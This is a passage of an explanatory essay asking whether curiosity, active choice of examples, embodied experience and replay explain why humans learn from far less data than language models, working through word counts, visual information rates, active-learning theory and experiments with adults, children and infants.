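# Do Curiosity, Embodied Experience and Replay Explain Why Humans Learn from Little Data?

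## What does it mean to say that people learn from less data than machines?

Sample efficiency is a measure of how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Computer scientists use the term for programs that learn, but it also applies to people and animals. By the usual counts, people are far more sample-efficient than machines. A child learns to talk, follow an argument and pick up the rules of a new board game after hearing some tens of millions of words. Companies train large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, on tens of trillions of words.

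One explanation is that the brain has a better learning algorithm, or rule for turning experience into knowledge and skill. Another is that people get better experience and make more use of it. They choose what to look at, act on the world and see what happens, often meet simple things before difficult ones, and replay the day's events in sleep. To choose between these explanations, we have to know how much less data people need, which depends heavily on what is counted as data.

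### The lifetime gap and the marginal gap

The definition doesn't specify what the learner knows at the start. Let N(s, k) be the amount of data a learner starting with knowledge k needs to reach skill s. The lifetime comparison is between a newborn baby and a network whose internal settings are still random, so k is as close to nothing as possible, and s is something like the general competence of an educated adult. The marginal comparison is between an adult who has been through school and a model that has finished its general training. It measures marginal sample efficiency, which is how much new data each needs to learn one more skill.

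Driving shows how much a learner's marginal and lifetime figures can differ. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2024) pointed out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. This figure is marginal because it counts only the practice in driving. The teenager has already been awake for something like 90,000 hours, and has spent them learning how heavy objects move and what other people are likely to do next. Including those hours makes the figure about 4,500 times larger. So it is a mistake to compare the 20 hours with everything that ever went into a self-driving system, because that compares the teenager's marginal figure with the machine's lifetime figure.

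In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a teenager learning to drive has had 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their cars, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of building physical intuition.

Patel thinks the marginal gap, the difference in how much data people and machines need to learn each further skill, is the harder one to explain away, and he has a point. Evolution and childhood might explain why a machine starting from scratch needs more data than a person, but they don't explain why it still needs more after its general training. For each further skill, Patel writes, AI companies hire at least hundreds of human experts to produce worked examples and marking schemes, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice,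 while a model in training may generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at every task.

A large language model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the user's request, with no further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. On tasks where it works, the gap between people and models in how much additional data they need looks small or absent. But in-context learning doesn't change the model, so the skill lasts only while the examples remain in its context. The money companies spend on experts is decent evidence that in-context learning does not yet cover what they want their models to do.

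### Counting words

The word counts are the least disputed numbers in the subject. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words over 18 years at 15 waking hours a day. That is about 200 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that developers use to measure text. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their day, are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

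Many companies don't disclose how many tokens they train their models on, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for both of its V4 models, about 160,000 times the human total. Patel describes the gap as close to a millionfold, which would require a corpus of about 200 trillion tokens, so his description fits only the upper part of his range.

The gap has grown quickly. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives figures for models trained on between half a trillion and 3.6 trillion tokens. Frank estimates that a child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, or about 60 million by age five. With two or three books a week from later childhood on, a well-read 20-year-old may reach 400 million. A child in a home with little talk hears perhaps 100,000 words a month and has encountered about 6 million by age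 five and 30 million by age 20. The gap was therefore at least three orders of magnitude for the most literate adults and up to five for children. DeepSeek's corpus is 80,000 times what the well-read adult has encountered and about a million times what the adult from the quiet home has.

The low end of Frank's range is more informative than the high end. He notes that even a child who hears very little language can still learn the rules of a new game at school. General reasoning therefore doesn't require the extra words that other children hear.

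The definition of sample efficiency requires both learners to reach the same skill, and the ratio doesn't show whether they do. Frank already worried about this, because researchers tend to test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. Frontier models now also have more breadth than any single adult, writing in dozens of languages and answering questions across law, medicine and programming. Some of those 32 trillion tokens went toward that breadth, and a fair ratio would discount them. Word counts alone can't show how many to discount, though breadth seems unlikely to explain the whole factor of 160,000.

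### Counting what the senses take in

Children do more than listen, and LeCun's lecture contains the best-known attempt to count the rest. He took a four-year-old who had been awake for 16,000 hours, and assumed 2 million nerve fibres running from the eyes to the brain, each carrying about 10 bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun estimated the language model's training data at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child receives 57 times as much data, which he rounded to 50. On these figures, a child has taken in more data than the model after about 300 hours of looking around.

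LeCun's estimate depends heavily on its figure of 10 bytes a second per fibre, which is probably too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, laid guinea pig retinas on an array of electrodes, projected films of natural scenes onto them and recorded the nerve cells that send signals down the optic nerve. The films imitated how images move across a living eye, such as when the gaze jumps or the scene drifts as the animal walks. The cells sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on their type. That makes about 875,000 bits a second across all 100,000 fibres, and a human retina, with ten times as many, would send about 10 million. So a fibre carries about 10 *bits* a second, whereas LeCun used 10 bytes, or 80 bits.

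At that rate, one eye sends a 12-year-old's brain 10 million bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so if it adds only a fifth, the two eyes send 12 million. Twelve years contain about 200 million waking seconds, at a little under 13 hours a day, so the total is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes. The text is assumed to be 40 trillion tokens, somewhat more than DeepSeek's corpus, at about four characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the text contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The 12-year-old's visual input is then 15 times the information in the text.

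The ratio depends heavily on two assumptions. If we measure the text by the 16 bits used to store each token, as LeCun did, and keep the same estimate for the eye, the ratio falls from 15 to about 4. Koch and colleagues also counted each cell's signal as independent, though they noted that neighbouring cells partly repeat one another. Allowing for this would lower the child's total and reduce the ratio further.

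LeCun seems to have come to a similar view. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and the four-year-old's visual intake at about the same, which removes the child's earlier fiftyfold lead. Spread over the same 16,000 hours and 2 million fibres, that intake is about 7 bits a second per fibre, well within Koch's range.

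A more awkward problem is where to count the data between eye and mind. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the 6 million cones in one eye, the cells that register colour and fine detail, can pass on 1.6 billion bits a second, while the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million. They put behaviour at around 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for instance, manages two words a second, at five characters a word and one bit a character. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives lower figures for the middle of the route, with 1 million bits a second leaving the retina and only 10,000 arriving at the layer of visual cortex that receives the signal.

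Each ratio in the table is one of these rates multiplied by the 12-year-old's 200 million waking seconds, then divided by the same 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text.

| Point of measurement | Source of the rate | Bits per second | Child's total as a multiple of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | Zheng and Meister | 1.6 billion | 2,000 |
| Both optic nerves | LeCun, 2024 | 160 million | 200 |
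| One optic nerve, upper limit | Zheng and Meister | 100 million | 125 |
| Both optic nerves, natural scenes | Koch and colleagues | 12 million | 15 |
| Output of the retina | *The restless brain* | 1 million | about 1 |
| Input layer of visual cortex | *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 1/80 |
| Behaviour and memorising | Zheng and Meister | 10 | 1/80,000 |

Depending on the row, the same child gets anywhere from two thousand times more data than the machine to eighty thousand times less. Zheng and Meister favour the bottom row. Somebody who took in information at a card champion's pace, day and night for a hundred years, would collect less than 4 gigabytes. To the objection that the brain might absorb much more without our noticing, they reply with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit, but adapting from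 edges at every angle to edges within a 40-degree range means learning only about 2 bits (log₂(180/40)).

That reply measures what the kitten retained, two bits, but sample efficiency is about how much looking it took to get there. Machines also retain much less than they train on. DeepSeek's larger V4 model, for example, has 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers after training on 32 trillion tokens. It is fairer to compare data at the point where it enters the learner, which for vision is most naturally the optic nerve. Counted there, a child's experience is of the same order as a frontier model's training corpus or a good deal larger, so the lifetime gap in raw data disappears.

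Patel disputes this. He puts a person's whole sensory intake up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, hundreds of times less than a frontier corpus. He gives no working, but 100 billion tokens over 18 years is about 4,500 bits a second at 16 bits a token, so he is in effect counting the signal near the visual cortex, after the eye and brain have discarded most of it. He also doubts that the sensory stream explains much, since people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Sensory data is also repetitive. Each second of a kitchen video is nearly the same as the one before, and a bit of that video is not obviously equivalent to a bit of a chemistry textbook. The sensory counts do show that a child learns from far more than almost nothing, but they don't show that the extra bits make the child intelligent.

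### Explanations, and a way to test them

Frank offered three explanations for the gap: evolution, rich sensory experience and the social way children encounter language. The wider literature adds several more, and they can all be true at once.

- Priors, meaning what a learner assumes or knows before it meets the data. Evolution may equip infants with expectations about objects, people and events. There is a limit to how much it can hand down, since the human genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes by Zheng and Meister's count and a frontier model takes up terabytes.
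- Active learning. A child who can point, ask and reach gets the example it wants next, while a language model gets whatever text its developers feed it. Curiosity, an internal drive that rewards seeking information for its own sake, may steer the choice.
- A curriculum, or helpful ordering of experience. Adults use fewer words and simpler sentences with small children.
- Embodied interaction: a child turns its head or drops a spoon and its next sensations change as a result, which may teach cause and effect in a way that passive watching cannot.
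- Replay, in which the brain reactivates stored experience during rest and sleep and may learn from it again. It seems to play a part in consolidation, the stabilising and reorganising of memories after the event.
- Brain size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model, by Patel's estimates, and larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, though he calculates that size alone falls far short of closing the gap.
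- A better learning algorithm, some rule for changing connections that gets more out of each experience than the methods developers use today.

Whether the brain's advantage lies in its algorithm or its experience matters a great deal for AI. Developers already own computers that can process tens of trillions of tokens. If the advantage lies in the algorithm, someone who found it could run it on those computers, which might suddenly support far more capable systems. If the advantage lies in the experience, developers would have to supply that experience, some of which may take real time to gather. According to Patel, the leading companies intend to automate AI research first and leave sample efficiency to the automated researchers. Meanwhile, they can tolerate inefficient training because they pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

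Researchers can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the learner by changing one while holding the other fixed. Any change in performance then comes from the one they changed. The BabyLM Challenge holds the data fixed and varies the learner. As The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes it, researchers compete to train the best language model on a set of either 10 million or 100 million words, amounts much closer to what a child hears by age 13. As an example of changing the data, Frank cites TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that a large model wrote with a small vocabulary. Small models trained on these stories were surprisingly competent.

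A full experiment would give children a language model's data and give machines a child's data, but only the second is possible. By LeCun's estimate, reading 10 trillion tokens at eight hours a day would take 170,000 years. If a machine fails to learn from a child's data, its learning rule might be worse, or the recording might lack something the child had, such as influence over what happened next. Frank raises this worry about BabyLM, where even the best design might fail without good data, such as conversation about the here and now. The effects of data and algorithm may also interact. Better data and a better algorithm might each cut the amount of data needed tenfold alone, but together cut it a thousandfold, or only twentyfold.

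The swap also assumes that the learning algorithm can be separated from the data, and for some of the explanations it can't. *Brains over Bots*, a press release on language learning from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, attributes children's advantage over AI to how they learn from information, not how much of it they get. That could mean that children have a better rule for changing connections, or that they explore, ask and play, which changes the information itself. The experience that curiosity produces is data, but the drive that produces it is a procedure, which a programmer could write. Giving a machine curiosity therefore changes both its algorithm and its data.

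Replay is also a procedure, and it raises the question of whether a second pass over an experience counts as more data. Patel counts a model's thousands of attempts at a training task as data, so one might fairly ask whether the hours people spend rehearsing in their heads count too. Machine learning researchers usually count only new interactions with the world or a simulation of it. Under that rule, a game of chess counts once as data for the person who played it, however many times she goes over it in her head afterward, and the review counts as computation.

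## How much data can a learner save by choosing its own examples?

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to see or which actions to try. A child who asks "is that one a dog?" about the animal she is least sure of learns more from the answer than she would from seeing another spaniel. Computer scientists have calculated how much data this saves on simple problems, and the savings range from almost nothing to a reduction by a factor of hundreds.

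### Finding a threshold

Suppose each number from 0 to 1 is labeled "no" if it is below some threshold and "yes" if it is above it, and a learner has to find the threshold to within 0.001. Each example is a number with its label.

A passive learner gets numbers at random and might guess that the threshold is the smallest number labelled "yes". That guess is off by more than 0.001 only if no example landed in the sliver of width 0.001 just above the threshold. Each example misses the sliver with probability 0.999, so n examples all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the learner needs

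0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

An active learner asks about 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the threshold lies below 0.5, so it asks about 0.25 next, and so on. Each answer halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, which leaves a width of 1/2ⁿ after n questions:

1/2ⁿ ≤ 0.001, so n ≥ log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97

A learner that chooses its own questions therefore needs 10, compared with about 3,000 random examples. Guessing the middle of the remaining interval reduces these figures to 9 and about 1,500, but the ratio is still in the hundreds.

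The ratio also grows with the accuracy required. The number of random examples grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the learner will accept, while the number of questions grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as an exponential speedup. Locating the threshold to within one part in a million takes a passive learner about 3 million examples and an active learner 20 questions. This 150,000-fold saving is about the same as the ratio of DeepSeek's corpus to the number of words a person encounters by age 18.

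A learner that can't invent numbers, and has to pick from those it comes across, saves labels but must still look at thousands of unlabelled numbers. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that it can match a passive learner given m labelled examples by asking for only log₂(m) + 1 labels, or about 13 instead of 3,000. A language model has no labels to save, because the next word in a text already serves as the label. It could save data only by skipping passages it would learn nothing from.

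### Where the saving disappears

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) shows that a small change to the problem can remove most of the savings. If the examples lie on the edge of a circle and a straight line separates "yes" from "no", the "no" side may be only a tiny slice. A slice covering a thousandth of the edge could be in any of a thousand separate places, and each "yes" rules out only one of them. To find the slice with 95% confidence, an active learner has to check about 950 places, while a passive learner needs about 3,000 random examples. The saving is about a factor of three and comes entirely from never checking the same place twice.

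A larger slice is much easier to learn. If it covers a tenth of the edge, a learner that asks at random will hit it within 29 questions 95% of the time. It can then find each end of the slice by bisection in about 10 questions, for a total of around 50. The saving therefore depends on which rule is true, even when the possible rules and the supply of examples stay the same.

Dasgupta generalised this by considering all pairs of rules that still fit the evidence and disagree on more than a fraction ε of examples. If the learner can always find a question that eliminates at least a fraction ρ of those pairs, whichever answer comes back, it needs roughly 1/ρ labels. For the threshold, ρ is a half, because some question always splits the rivals evenly. For the tiny slice, ρ falls to ε. Dasgupta pictures this case as a star, with the rule "everything is yes" at the centre and a spoke to each rival,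 and each question cuts off one spoke.

A large supply of unlabelled examples can sometimes make large savings possible again. Dasgupta adds a few points from a second circle, placed so that any line cutting a tiny slice from the main circle cuts the second one in half. The learner runs a binary search on the second circle, uses the result to work out where the slice must be, and finishes with a few more questions. This takes very few labels, but the learner may have to look through an enormous number of examples to find the helpful ones. Savings are also large when the line has to pass through the centre of the data. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) extends that result to a wide family of distributions, including the bell curve.

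Wrong answers reduce the saving too, by an amount that depends on where they fall. Suppose every answer has the same chance p of being wrong. Then an answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Placing the threshold to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits, so even a perfect questioner needs about 19 questions on average if a tenth of the answers are wrong, and about 340 if four in ten are. Errors of this kind slow the passive learner as well, so choosing keeps its lead. Castro, Kalish and colleagues, in *Human Active Learning* (2008), give the formulas. With the right strategy, an active learner's expected error after n questions is at most

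2 × (√(½ + √(p(1 − p))))ⁿ

which shrinks by a constant factor with each question. No passive learner's error can shrink faster than 1/n.

But real categories are usually most ambiguous near the boundary, which is where a good questioner wants to ask. Suppose that for a fifth of all cases, "yes" is correct either 50.25% or 49.75% of the time, and the learner has to find out which. The wrong choice adds half a percentage point of error on those cases, or 0.1 points overall, the same margin as in the threshold problem. Telling the two possibilities apart with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 labels from the ambiguous cases. An active learner can ask only about those cases, while a passive learner meets one in every five examples and so needs five times as many labels, about 540,000. Choosing examples lets a learner skip the easy cases but doesn't make the hard ones any clearer. In general,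 if the best available rule still errs on a fraction ν of cases, a learner needs on the order of (ν/ε)² labels to come within ε of that rule's error rate, whatever its strategy.

### People who choose and people who receive

Castro and colleagues also gave the threshold problem to 33 students, as a story about alien eggs that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs mostly hatched snakes and smooth ones mostly hatched birds, and the students had to find the boundary between the two. Fourteen students chose which egg to hatch next by scrolling through the shapes, while 13 watched eggs that the computer picked at random. Each student did five rounds of 45 eggs, with 0 to 40% of the hatchings misleading, and guessed the boundary after every third egg.

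The students who chose did better than those who watched when few of the hatchings were misleading. When 40% were misleading, the two groups did about the same. The choosers' error shrank by a roughly constant factor per question, as theory predicts, but much more slowly than it could have. The table shows how many questions it takes to halve the error, calculated from the shrinkage rates that Castro and colleagues measured.

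| Misleading answers | Questions to halve the error, by the theoretical guarantee | Questions to halve the error, students |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 22 |
| 5% | 4 | 17 |
| 10% | 6 | 19 |
| 20% | 13 | 23 |
| 40% | about 140 | about 140 |

Eyesight may explain part of the shortfall. People could only just tell apart two eggs that differed by 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, which leaves about 17 distinguishable shapes. A perfect questioner would reach that limit after four or five questions, so a line fitted through all 45 would underestimate the early rate of learning. The students who watched also did much worse than theory predicts. At two of the five noise levels, their guesses showed no reliable improvement as they saw more examples. So choosing helped people partly because they made poor use of examples they hadn't chosen.

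### Why identical data can be worth less to somebody else

People who choose their own examples might do better because they pick better ones, or because choosing changes what they do with them. Psychologists separate these explanations with a yoked design, in which a second person sees the examples the first person chose, in the same order, without choosing any.

Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, divided 180 students into choosers, who picked their own examples, students who saw random examples, and yoked students, who each saw the examples a chooser had picked. Everyone saw 128 drawings of television antennas, each a circle with a line through it, that received one of two channels. For some students the channel depended on one feature, such as the size of the circle. For others it depended on size and angle combined. The choosers were more accurate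 than both other groups on both kinds of rule, and the yoked students did no better than those who saw random antennas. The choosers who picked examples close to the true boundary between the channels learned most, but their yoked partners did not benefit from the same examples. On the one-feature rule, the yoked students with the most informative examples tended to score lowest, though that trend just missed statistical significance.

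Two ideal learners who began with the same beliefs and saw the same examples would end with the same beliefs, whoever chose the examples, because each would weigh every example against every rule that could be true. People seem to keep only one or two rules in mind. Suppose Anna has worked out that size matters and that the boundary lies somewhere between 40 and 50 millimetres, so she tries 45. Ben, her yoked partner, who sees the same examples, still suspects the angle. He sees medium-sized circles, all at much the same angle, that switch between channels for no reason he can detect. Anna's example helps her locate the boundary but hardly helps Ben test his rule. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, call this a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias, because people gather data to test their own hypothesis and the data therefore suit them better than anybody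 else.

Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, warn that yoked learners may do worse simply because they find the lack of control distracting, are slower to turn their attention to each new example, or are less engaged. The deficit itself still looks solid. MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the antenna task online and found a larger advantage for choosing than the original experiment had (0.73 standard deviations against 0.47). Their yoked learners also did worse than the choosers, despite seeing the same data.

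In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked 306 adults to find out which of four objects switched on a machine, and whether the machine needed all of those objects at once or any one of them. On the harder "all" rule, 69% of the people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of yoked observers, who only saw another person's tests. Another group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded, not far above guessing. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only when the learner sees its result. The 12% may exaggerate how much this matters, since seeing results from a different test would be confusing.

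Six language models attempted the same problem. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, solved 22 of 24 "all" problems in about 10 tests each, while 34 of 51 people who ran their own tests solved theirs in about 11. A machine can evidently choose its experiments about as well as an ordinary adult, although the other five models solved only between 1 and 15 problems. Neither people nor models were close to ideal, since there are 32 possible explanations at the start and five questions that each ruled out half of those remaining would identify the right one.

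### When the learner asks the wrong questions

Choosing its own examples can also mislead a learner. Suppose again that the examples are numbers from 0 to 1, but only those between 0.3 and 0.4 are "yes". A learner that assumes a single threshold, with "yes" above it, asks about 0.5 and gets "no". It concludes that the threshold is higher, asks about 0.75, then 0.875, and gets "no" each time. After ten questions it is sure that nearly all numbers are "no". It is wrong about a tenth of them and has no reason to ask about those. Ten random examples would have had a 65% chance of including at least one "yes".

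People who choose their own examples can end up refining the wrong idea. In Markant's *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning* (2016), 112 people chose their own examples of either circles with a line through them or rectangles. With the circles, they reached 94% accuracy when the rule depended on one feature and 71% when it combined two. With the rectangles, whose height and width are easy to compare at a glance, they reached 81% on one-feature rules and 88% on two-feature rules. Even in the last round, more than a third of those learning a one-feature rule from rectangles were still answering by a two-feature rule. Everyone in this experiment chose their own examples, so it can't show that watching would have been better. Markant reports that choosing gave no advantage on two-feature rules in his 2014 experiment with Gureckis, though the 2010 experiment and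 MacDonald and Frank's both found one.

Seeing random examples before choosing their own seems to help people learn. MacDonald and Frank gave some people a block of random examples followed by a block they chose, and gave others the reverse order. Those who saw random examples first improved more and chose better examples. Explaining a good strategy may work less well. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), machine-written explanations of how to pick informative examples did not improve people's choices.

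### Choosing in childhood

Recent evidence that choice helps children learn from little data is mixed. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) taught 95 children aged 5 to 7 what determines how much water an object displaces. Some children predicted each result before seeing it. The others saw predictions attributed to a fictitious child. These came from a computer model of an ideal learner that started with each child's own beliefs, so that the predictions would make sense to them. Both groups saw the same results. Afterwards, the children who made their own predictions scored 91%, compared with 81% for the others, and on new kinds of problem they scored 75%, compared with 67%. The effect is small, and improvement from the first test to the last did not differ reliably between the groups. None of the children chose which examples they saw, so any benefit came from making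 their own predictions.

Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025) found no advantage from choosing in younger children. In *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning*, they tracked the eyes of 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months. In one group, an infant who looked at an object for 0.7 seconds heard its name. A second group heard names in a random order, and a third in an order that another infant had chosen. All three groups learned the words. With 25 infants in a group, the study could have missed a small advantage. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. In one, 30-month-olds remembered more names from categories that interested them, but a touch-screen study of two- and three-year-olds found no gain from choosing.

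Young children are also poor at choosing strategically. In *Children Strategically Decide What to Practice*, Serko, Leonard and Ruggeri (2025) showed 190 children aged 4 to 8 an easy game and a hard one, and let them practise one before a test. Children who knew which game the test would use practised that one. When the test could use either game, only those aged 6 and over reliably practised the hard one. This counts against the idea that strategic choice explains why humans learn from little data, because children have learned most of their grammar and thousands of words by that age. Any benefit toddlers get from choosing their own examples must come without much planning.

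### Learning from one's own mistakes

People also shape their data without meaning to, because their own attempts affect what they see next. A teenager who takes a bend too wide then gets practice at steering back into lane. Language models mostly don't get this kind of data in pretraining, when they train on trillions of words that people wrote. A model does predict each next word and adjust when it is wrong, much as Brod's children guessed and then saw the result. But it then continues from the author's word instead of its own, so its training doesn't include the consequences of its mistakes.

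Learning only from correct performances can lead to many more errors. Suppose a learner slips on 1% of steps in a 100-step task and, because it has never seen how to recover, stays lost after its first slip. It gets 37 steps wrong on average, compared with one for a learner that has practised recovering.

Developers have added this kind of practice. In 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that attempted problems with checkable answers and was trained to make its successful attempts more likely. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70% without any worked solutions to copy. But R1-Zero began as a model that had already read 14.8 trillion tokens, so it practised after a great deal of passive learning, which is the order that worked best for MacDonald and Frank's volunteers.

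Learning from one's own attempts doesn't guarantee sample efficiency either. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, points to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself and trained on 40 million games. A person who played 20 games a day for 70 years would play about half a million. Patel's figure of hundreds or thousands of attempts per task is for models that already learn from their own output, so this kind of practice has not closed the marginal gap.

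### How much of the gap could choice explain?

We can roughly estimate the saving from f, the share of a child's experience that the child chose, and s, the number of passive examples that each chosen one replaces. The child learns as much as a passive learner would from 1 − f + f × s times as much experience.

Nobody has measured what share of its experience a child chooses in ordinary life, or how many passive examples (s) each chosen one replaces. In the worked cases above, s is 3 for the hidden slice, 5 for the murky fifth and 300 for the clean threshold. If a child chose a third of its experience, these values would multiply its effective data by 1.7, 2.3 and about 100, or between 0.2 and 2 orders of magnitude. The lifetime gap in words is 160,000-fold, a little over five orders of magnitude. To cover all of it, each chosen example would have to replace about 480,000 passive ones.

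One order of magnitude is a reasonable central guess for the saving, which requires each chosen example to be worth about 28 passive ones. The upper estimate of two orders of magnitude assumes that children question almost perfectly and that most of what they learn resembles finding a clean threshold, but Castro's adult students needed about 20 questions where an ideal learner needs one or two. The estimate also treats a language model's text as a random sample, but developers already filter that text for quality, which gives the model some of the benefit of choice and lowers the figure.

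## How does curiosity steer people and machines towards useful experience?

A toddler can't work out which experience would teach it most, as an ideal questioner would. Curiosity might guide it to some of those experiences with less computation. If learning is rewarding in itself, a child can seek that reward as it seeks food. How well this works depends on what the brain rewards. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several reward signals, some of which would lead a learner to places where there is nothing to learn.

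### Three candidate signals

The simplest signal is prediction error, which rewards a learner for being wrong. If the learner predicts x̂ and then observes x, the reward is

r = |x − x̂|

A learner that predicts probabilities can instead use surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the event that occurred. An event assigned a probability of 1 scores 0 bits, and one assigned a probability of 1/4 scores 2 bits.

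Uncertainty rewards the learner for not knowing the answer in advance. Researchers usually measure it as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the learner gives to each possible answer. A yes-or-no question reaches the maximum of 1 bit when both answers seem equally likely.

Learning progress rewards a fall in error:

LP = average error earlier − average error recently

Suppose a girl has three guessing games, each with two possible answers. She has mastered the first, is halfway to working out the rule of the second, and can only guess at the third, which is a coin toss. In the table, she is assumed to be as unsure as her recent errors warrant.

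| Game | Earlier errors | Recent errors (prediction error) | Uncertainty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Half-learned rule | 40% | 25% | 0.81 bits | 15 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |

Suppose a learner can either predict coin flips or practise a rule she has half learned. If she seeks out prediction error or uncertainty, she will keep choosing the coin, because practice never gets her error rate below half. If she seeks out learning progress, she will choose the rule, then move on once she has mastered it and her progress drops to zero. Computer scientists call getting stuck on something unpredictable the noisy TV problem, after an imaginary robot that watches static forever because it can never predict the next frame.

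Uncertainty can escape the trap if the learner separates not knowing the next toss from not knowing the coin. After a few hundred tosses the girl still can't call the next one, but she knows that the coin is fair. Information gain captures this by measuring how far an observation changes what the learner believes:

IG = Σ p′ᵢ log₂(p′ᵢ / pᵢ)

where p is the belief before and p′ the belief after. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes a line of work that defines curiosity as a drive to maximise the expected value of this quantity. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, give an example in which a picture can appear in any of four places. At first each place has a probability of 25%. The picture appears top left, so the learner raises that place to 40% and lowers the others to 20%. The event had a surprisal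 of 2 bits but brought an information gain of only 0.08 bits. If the learner keeps updating in the same way, the ninth appearance in the same place brings about 0.001 bits.

Learning progress has weaknesses of its own. Measuring it takes data, since a learner has to compare two noisy error rates. If the girl compares her last eight coin guesses with the seven before them, the two error rates will typically differ by about 26 percentage points through luck alone. Reducing that difference to 5 points takes 200 guesses in each group. She also can't measure progress on a game she has never tried, so she needs some other reason to try it, such as novelty.

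Progress can also be negative. If the rule of a game changes, a learner's errors jump, and a learner that avoids negative progress leaves just when there is something new to find out. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) proposes a formula that uses the size of the change regardless of its sign, so that a sudden worsening also attracts the learner.

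### What holds an infant's attention

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged 7 to 8 months animated boxes that opened repeatedly. Each box had its own probability, from 0 to 1, of containing a toy when it opened. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for more than a second. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate the surprisal of each opening, or how unexpected it was given what the infant had already seen.

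Infants were most likely to look away when an opening was either very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when its surprise was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 42%. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.049). It was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop up from three boxes.

Learning progress fits the results better than prediction error, since very predictable and very erratic boxes both offer little to learn. If infants simply sought prediction error, the most surprising events would have held their attention longest. But Kidd and colleagues didn't test whether the infants learned more from the events they preferred, and left that for later research.

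De Boer's study of 8-month-old infants gives more direct evidence about which signal matters. The infants saw pictures appear in one of four places, with the most likely place used 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. They looked longer when an appearance offered more information gain, but surprise had no reliable effect once the analysis accounted for information gain. The longer looking shows a preference here too, although the infants did learn the pattern, and their eyes reached predictable pictures faster than unpredictable ones.

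*Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) gives better evidence that curiosity improves learning. In the study, 110 infants aged 11 months saw either an event that seemed to break the laws of physics or a nearly identical one that didn't. In one trick, described in *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*, an object hidden behind one screen reappeared from behind another. Infants who had seen the impossible event learned a new property of the object more readily, and they explored it more than they explored a new toy. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they also explored in ways that suited the surprise, banging a toy car that had seemed to pass through a wall, and picking up and dropping one that had seemed to roll across a gap without falling.

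These results seem to conflict with Kidd's, since an object passing through a wall is very surprising, yet the infants didn't turn away. They may have stayed interested because the car broke a rule that had always held, so there was probably something to discover about it, while an erratic toy box follows no rule. Infants also respond to milder surprises. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds watched someone draw balls, apparently at random, from two boxes of mixed colours. The infants spent more time reaching into the box that had produced balls of a single colour.

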